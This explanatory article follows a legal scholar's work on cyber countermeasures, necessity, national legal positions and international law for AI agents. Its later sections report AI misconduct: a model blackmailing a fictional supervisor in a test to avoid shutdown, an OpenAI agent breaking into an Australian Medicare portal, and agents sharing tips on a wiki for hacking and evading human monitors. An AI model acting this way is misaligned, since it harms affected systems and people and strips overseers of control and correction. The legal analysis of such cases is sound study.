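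Estonia's proposal goes beyond these obligations. In 2019 its president said that states not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim, and compared this to collective self-defence. Dias finds no legal basis for this, even if the victim consents. Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu, who teach international law at Oxford and Cambridge, reach the same conclusion in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024). They call these measures "proxy countermeasures" and reject the analogy with self-defence. They distinguish them from four other forms of cooperation: coordinated but separate action, lending officials or agencies, joint action, and assistance. They consider all five lawful if the helping state has its own right to take countermeasures.

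The two works differ on assistance by a state that has no right to take countermeasures itself. Suppose an ally tells Costa Rica where the attackers' servers are, and Costa Rica disables them. Dias sees no obstacle if sharing the information breaks none of the ally's own obligations and Costa Rica meets all the conditions for a countermeasure, because there is then no wrongful act in which the ally could be complicit. If Costa Rica did not meet those conditions, the ally could be responsible if it contributed significantly, knew the conditions were unmet or deliberately ignored the evidence, and could not lawfully have disabled the servers itself. Jackson and Paddeu find it plausible that such assistance is lawful, but think that essential features of countermeasures put this in question.

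Their caution seems justified, because Dias stresses that a countermeasure is excused only between the injured state and the responsible one. Extending that excuse to a helper takes a further step. But a ban on assistance would leave the right to take countermeasures mainly to states with strong cyber forces of their own. The two works' agreement on proxy countermeasures is not wholly independent, since Jackson and Paddeu thank Dias for comments on their drafts and she cites their article.

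### Brazil's doubts

Brazil has more basic doubts about countermeasures. In 2021 it said that views differed on whether state practice was widespread enough to make them, and the requirements for them, part of customary international law. It wanted further discussion of whether they are lawful at all, in cyberspace or elsewhere. It also warned that attackers can disguise an operation as someone else's and that fast exchanges can escalate. Brazil had already told the UN General Assembly's legal committee in 1992 that recognising countermeasures meant denying the equality of states.

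Dias considers an injured state's basic right to take countermeasures well established. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, but the court did not question that countermeasures can be lawful. Most states that commented on the Commission's drafts also accepted the right. Most critics objected to the policy rather than the law, with Brazil and Uruguay among the exceptions.

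This is a good answer on whether states have a right to take countermeasures, but the conditions for using that right are less certain. The United States also doubted that most of these conditions were customary law, but it wanted fewer restrictions, whereas Brazil feared abuse by powerful states. In 2024, the African Union expressly reserved its position on whether countermeasures are legal. A government that accepts Dias's conclusions could therefore still be in a dispute with one that does not accept the rules she starts from.

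### When no state is to blame

None of this helps a victim that cannot connect an attack to any state, but the plea of necessity might. It can excuse a breach of international law when the breach is the only way for a state to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. It does not require anyone to have broken the law first, so a government could invoke it to disable a server abroad without knowing who controlled it.

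Germany said in 2021 that necessity may, in narrow circumstances, justify active counter-operations when the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence are not met, according to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*. At Chatham House, Dias worked on a project, supported by the Japanese embassy in London, to develop a shared understanding of the plea among governments, companies, academics and civil society. The project started from the premise that the origin of cyber operations is often unclear, which had led some to consider hack-backs.

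Costa Rica could have argued strongly that its health services were an essential interest. It would have found it harder to show that a hack-back was the only way to protect them, since it could also restore its systems with foreign help. A plea of necessity is riskier for bystanders than a countermeasure, because the state whose territory is affected may have done nothing wrong. The African Union also reserved its position on the limits of this defence.

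### National positions

Many of these disagreements persist because most governments have not said what they think the law is. Dias therefore advised states to publish national positions, official statements of how they think international law applies to cyber activities. Such statements can be evidence of what states accept as law, and silence can sometimes count as consent. She also urged governments to base their positions on general international law, because a rule they endorse for cyber activities may later affect trade or armed conflict. She added that many states in the Global South lacked the legal knowledge and technical capacity to take part.

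She worked on that problem with Kubo Mačák, a law professor at Exeter, and Ágnes Kasper, the head of law at CCDCOE. Their guide, the Exeter Centre for International Law's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, draws on roundtables held with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. It covers why to publish a position, how to prepare one, which legal questions to consider and how to present it, and includes a two-page checklist. They launched it at a conference in Tallinn while Dias was at Partnership on AI, according to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook*. *Manuel relatif à l’élaboration d’une position nationale sur le droit international* (Mačák, Dias and Kasper, 2025) gives the same guidance in French, an official language in many African states.

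By May 2026, 37 states had published positions, and Kenya was the only African one, according to the University of Exeter's *Major new study will empower African nations to harness international law*. Dias attributes the low African number to limited capacity, not lack of interest, since African governments have been active in UN discussions. The article announced a project that she leads with GIZ, Germany's development agency, in partnership with the African Union. The project follows the 2024 roundtable in Addis Ababa, which 24 of the Union's member states attended. Plans include a workshop at the Union's headquarters there, simulation exercises, exchanges between governments and expert comments on draft positions.

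The African Union's common position supports Dias on this point. It covers sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence in detail, and encourages member states to issue their own statements. It leaves the most for those states to decide on countermeasures and necessity, the two subjects of her work at Chatham House.

Some African governments may wonder how neutral the help is. Germany, which funds GIZ, accepts that necessity can justify counter-operations. Estonia, whose foreign ministry helped produce the Handbook, favours collective countermeasures. Mačák says the aim is not to prescribe a single approach. The expert comments on drafts will be the hardest part to keep neutral, because advice on whether a legal argument is sound can easily become advice on which view to take.

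The number of published positions was still 37 on 22 October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for UNIDIR. Five months is a short time for ministries to agree on a legal text, and the count does not include unpublished drafts. Dias acknowledged in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* that the process may not end in publication. Governments can also state shared views without a national position. Egypt, Ghana and Senegal joined 30 other states, including Brazil, in a statement that Switzerland read out at the United Nations. The statement described clarifying how international law applies in cyberspace as central to the work of the UN's new forum on the subject.

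## Applying existing international law to AI agents

### Online speech and the software that spreads it

Before she worked on AI agents, Dias returned to the subject of her 2018 post, harmful speech online. At Jesus College, Oxford, she led Just Speech, a project on online hate speech in international law. The University of Oxford's *Tackling online hate speech* explains that the term ranges from expressions of hatred to incitement to violence, which the law treats differently. She aimed to identify which rules apply to each kind of speech and to advise governments, platforms and users on their responsibilities. She also directed a documentary on the subject and interviewed David Kaye, a former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, and Theodor Meron, a former judge of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, for it. According to the college, the film's main message is that no single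 policy suits every country, but international law gives governments and platforms common principles to start from.

A second project, Beat the Algorithm, dealt with the software that recommends posts and helps platforms decide which to remove. The British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust funded it, according to ELAC, and it aimed to develop legal and computational models for such software that respect human rights. It started from the premise that platforms rank posts by the reactions they provoke, which helps harmful content spread. The University of Oxford lists the project's outputs as including an interview with the Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen, a planned article on incitement, and a workshop in May 2024 with the digital rights group Access Now.

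Recommendation software complicates the question of criminal liability that Dias raised in 2018, because it can show a hateful post to millions of users without anyone at the company choosing it. AI agents raise a similar problem because they may do harm that nobody asked for. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using online tools, with limited human supervision.

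### What states and companies should do

In *AI Agents and Global Governance*, Dias (2025) considers how far existing international law can deal with such harm. Partnership on AI published the paper on 16 September 2025, and she later set out the argument more briefly in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article for Just Security. She divides the risks into cross-border harm, such as interference in elections or damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to human rights. As in her work with Akande and Coco, she assumes that general rules of international law apply to new technology.

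The rules on sovereignty and non-intervention limit what states may do with their own agents. For example, a state may not use an agent to cause physical harm abroad or to interfere in another country's democratic processes. Dias adds that international law protects agents that perform "inherently governmental functions", whether a public body or a company runs them. Her list of these functions includes healthcare, education, agriculture and financial services. This is a broad reading, because many governments leave farming and banking largely to private business, and some would regard an attack on a bank's AI agent as an ordinary crime.

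Due diligence covers agents that other people develop or use on a state's territory. Dias writes that a state "arguably" has to try to prevent or reduce the harm these agents do abroad, including harm to foreign companies and individuals. This applies whether the agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it. The qualifier is needed because Britain, Israel and others have doubted that the duty applies to cyber operations.

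Human rights treaties require states to respect people's rights and to protect those rights from violation by others. Privacy is a concern because an agent that manages someone's affairs needs access to their files, emails and calendar, and may leak them to other applications. Dias also worries about manipulation, citing Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. This happened in a test that Anthropic had constructed, and the supervisor was fictional. The result is evidence of what a model may do under pressure, but not of how often agents manipulate people in ordinary use.

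These treaties do not bind companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, however, companies should prevent and reduce harm to human rights, and Dias applies this to the design, development and deployment of agents. She also mentions the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, whose voluntary commitments include protecting critical infrastructure. According to Partnership on AI's summary of her paper, companies also benefit from following global standards and from calling out unlawful conduct by states.

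In the article, Dias recommends that governments and companies test agents before and after release and run systems that detect failures. Partnership on AI's *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* describes a companion paper with guidance on monitoring agents as they work so that operators can prevent critical failures. Dias also recommends limiting what agents are designed to be able to do and keeping enough human oversight of high-stakes decisions in fields such as immigration and healthcare. She adds that people harmed by agents should have an effective remedy and that critical infrastructure should have backups.

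These are sensible precautions, but she addresses the list to governments and companies together. The list does not separate what due diligence already obliges a state to require from what is only good practice, a distinction that would matter to a government accused of carelessness.

### The gaps she concedes

Dias acknowledges that international accountability for harm by AI agents "is not a given". She writes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, but agents can be unpredictable. Enforcement is also weak. The Security Council is often paralysed, and companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, so much depends on individual states and their courts.

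Her point about attribution is clearly right for an agent that a company runs for its own purposes, but less obviously right for one that an army or a ministry runs. It would be strange if a ministry could avoid responsibility for a task by giving it to software instead of an official. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for making states' agents obey treaties, favours attributing an agent's actions to the state that deploys it. But it relies on an "evolutive" reading of the International Law Commission's articles, which lets their meaning develop over time, so the question is not yet settled.

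The concession about foreseeability fits due diligence, but it may be too generous to states because other rules may not require foresight. An article on International Law Blog (2026) argues that whether a state has used force depends on objective facts, not its intentions. Tsvetelina van Benthem, who wrote a book chapter with Dias, raises the same issue for sovereignty in EJIL:Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026). She imagines a state whose defensive AI system, unknown to the people who deployed it, carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. If the rule does not require intent, the first state could be responsible for an operation it never foresaw.

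*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* objects more broadly that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This is unconvincing for due diligence, because state A in the hospital example was at fault for ignoring a warning and would have been equally at fault if the attacker had been a malfunctioning program.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Dias published both works before June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The analysis below applies her framework to the case but is not her own.

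Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

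The company had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) puts the delay at 84 days.

OpenAI is an American company, so the first state to consider is the United States, assuming that the agent operated from there. Nothing indicates that the US government instructed, directed or controlled the test. The break-in is therefore not attributable to the United States, and the remaining question is whether the country met its due diligence obligations.

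The *Corfu Channel* duty applies only if the act was contrary to Australia's rights. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, van Benthem explains, a state's sovereignty can be violated by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Running public health insurance is probably such a function, but reading files on a separate statistics server hardly interfered with it. The African Union's view that even slight unauthorised access violates sovereignty would help Australia, but that view concerns access by states.

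The no-harm principle requires significant harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australian officials still had to investigate with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and nobody could tell Stone what this had cost.

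Even if Australia could overcome these difficulties, it would have to show what the United States should have known by June. The US government could hardly have known about this agent, since OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion only in August. There had been general warnings. According to Irregular, a company that studies AI systems' hacking abilities, Anthropic showed in June 2025 that agents based on 16 leading models could blackmail people or help with corporate espionage in tests. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes security agencies, including the American ones, warned that AI could make security measures outdated within months. But the agency heads were mainly concerned with adversaries who use AI, not with a company's own test.

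There were more specific signs, but the government probably would not have seen them. According to a New York Times report that Stone cites, OpenAI employees had warned that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, but the company did not heed them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German wiki as a private message board to exchange tips on hacking and evading human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but this became public only in September.

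The United States could therefore have foreseen that some agent would eventually break into some system, but probably not this intrusion. That might not be a complete defence, given the stricter duty to have institutions that can learn of threats. Australia's best argument would be about whether American law gave the government any means of finding out what developers' agents were doing. That argument would be stronger after another incident. By the end of September, OpenAI's review had found attempted intrusions at several other sites, including US government ones, so a government that did nothing afterwards could not easily claim that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

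Australia also had duties, most clearly to its own population. Human rights law requires it to take reasonable steps to protect people's health data, including from foreign companies. The portal was separate from the patient records, so this incident does not establish a breach of that duty. But it did expose weaknesses in the response, as staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office heard of the incident only after nine days.

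Australia has few international remedies. It cannot take countermeasures without proving that the United States broke an obligation, and a plea of necessity does not help once the danger has passed. It can complain to the US government or deal directly with OpenAI. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was unacceptable, and the company apologised in September.

Domestic law has not been much more help so far. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), considers agents a "poor fit" for unauthorised access offences. An agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed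 it did. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also finds that hacking law assumes human intent. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the incident.

In November the Australian government announced a regulator with power to penalise AI companies, including for failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for cases where a model does harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Such an offence would place a duty something like due diligence on the company itself, so Australia would not need to prove any fault by the United States. Under the principle of legality, the subject of Dias's first book, the offence could not apply to what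 happened in June 2026.

### New agreements or existing law

The case supports those who want new international rules. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Albanese responded to the breach by emphasising the need for global safeguards. In 2025, more than 300 experts and 90 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The signatories were particularly concerned about agents, because some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively and companies were giving them more autonomy.

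Dias does not oppose the Global Call in her article, but she argues that governments should not overlook existing law, which took decades to negotiate and can be used while geopolitical tensions make new agreements difficult. The two positions can be quite close. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for a ban on uses such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, but maintains that red lines would only apply existing human rights law to AI. It also describes that law as binding on companies. Dias's account is more accurate, since the main human rights treaties bind states, and a company has a legal duty only when a state imposes one.

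*Treaty-Following AI* goes further, proposing that states build their agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. The paper argues that a treaty on advanced AI would be hard to enforce by ordinary means. Inspectors would have to examine how each government uses its agents, which could expose secrets. An agent might also find loopholes in the text, whether or not its government had told it to. If agents refused unlawful tasks, each state could be more confident that the others were complying.

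The proposal would not have prevented the Medicare breach. It covers agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later. It also depends on developers being able to make an agent reliably refuse certain actions, but OpenAI's agent did something its developers had not intended.

States might do more good with a more modest agreement to require prompt notice of intrusions from their own developers and pass it on to the affected country. Existing law gives Australia an argument about what the United States should have known, but it sets no fixed deadline for anyone to tell Australia about the intrusion. Stone wants disclosure to be a legal duty because AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs. The notice requirement would be new, but it would build on the duty to warn that Coco and de Souza Dias find in due diligence.

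### The United Nations and AI assurance

Dias wanted the UN to help settle such questions. In 2025 it had announced two bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. She proposed that both address AI agents. Partnership on AI presented its work on agents at events alongside that year's General Assembly. The Dialogue's first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Partners.

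She also called for a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights, an independent expert who would clarify how existing law applies to agents. It is unclear whether the UN has acted on her proposal. A rapporteur could study cases like the Medicare breach and recommend an interpretation of the law, but could not compel governments or companies to accept it.

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, her last listed paper for Partnership on AI, covers policy strategies for developing economies on assurance, the process of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. It is dated 18 February 2026 in Partnership on AI's *Resource Library*. Two days later, Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI presented a paper on global assurance, probably this one, at the AI summit in India. According to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), the paper Finlay presented was meant to help national policymakers include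 assurance in their plans for AI industries.

Assurance matters for her legal argument because what due diligence requires of a state depends on its capacity. A government with nobody able to test an agent will find it harder to foresee what the agent might do and to prove afterwards what went wrong. Partnership on AI had identified poor incentives and limited access to documentation as obstacles to effective assurance. Independent testers in a country that only imports AI systems depend on foreign companies for that documentation.

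Dias continued to work on AI agents after moving to Exeter. Exeter Law School announced an online talk by her on the human rights risks of AI agents for 6 May 2026, six weeks before the Medicare breach.
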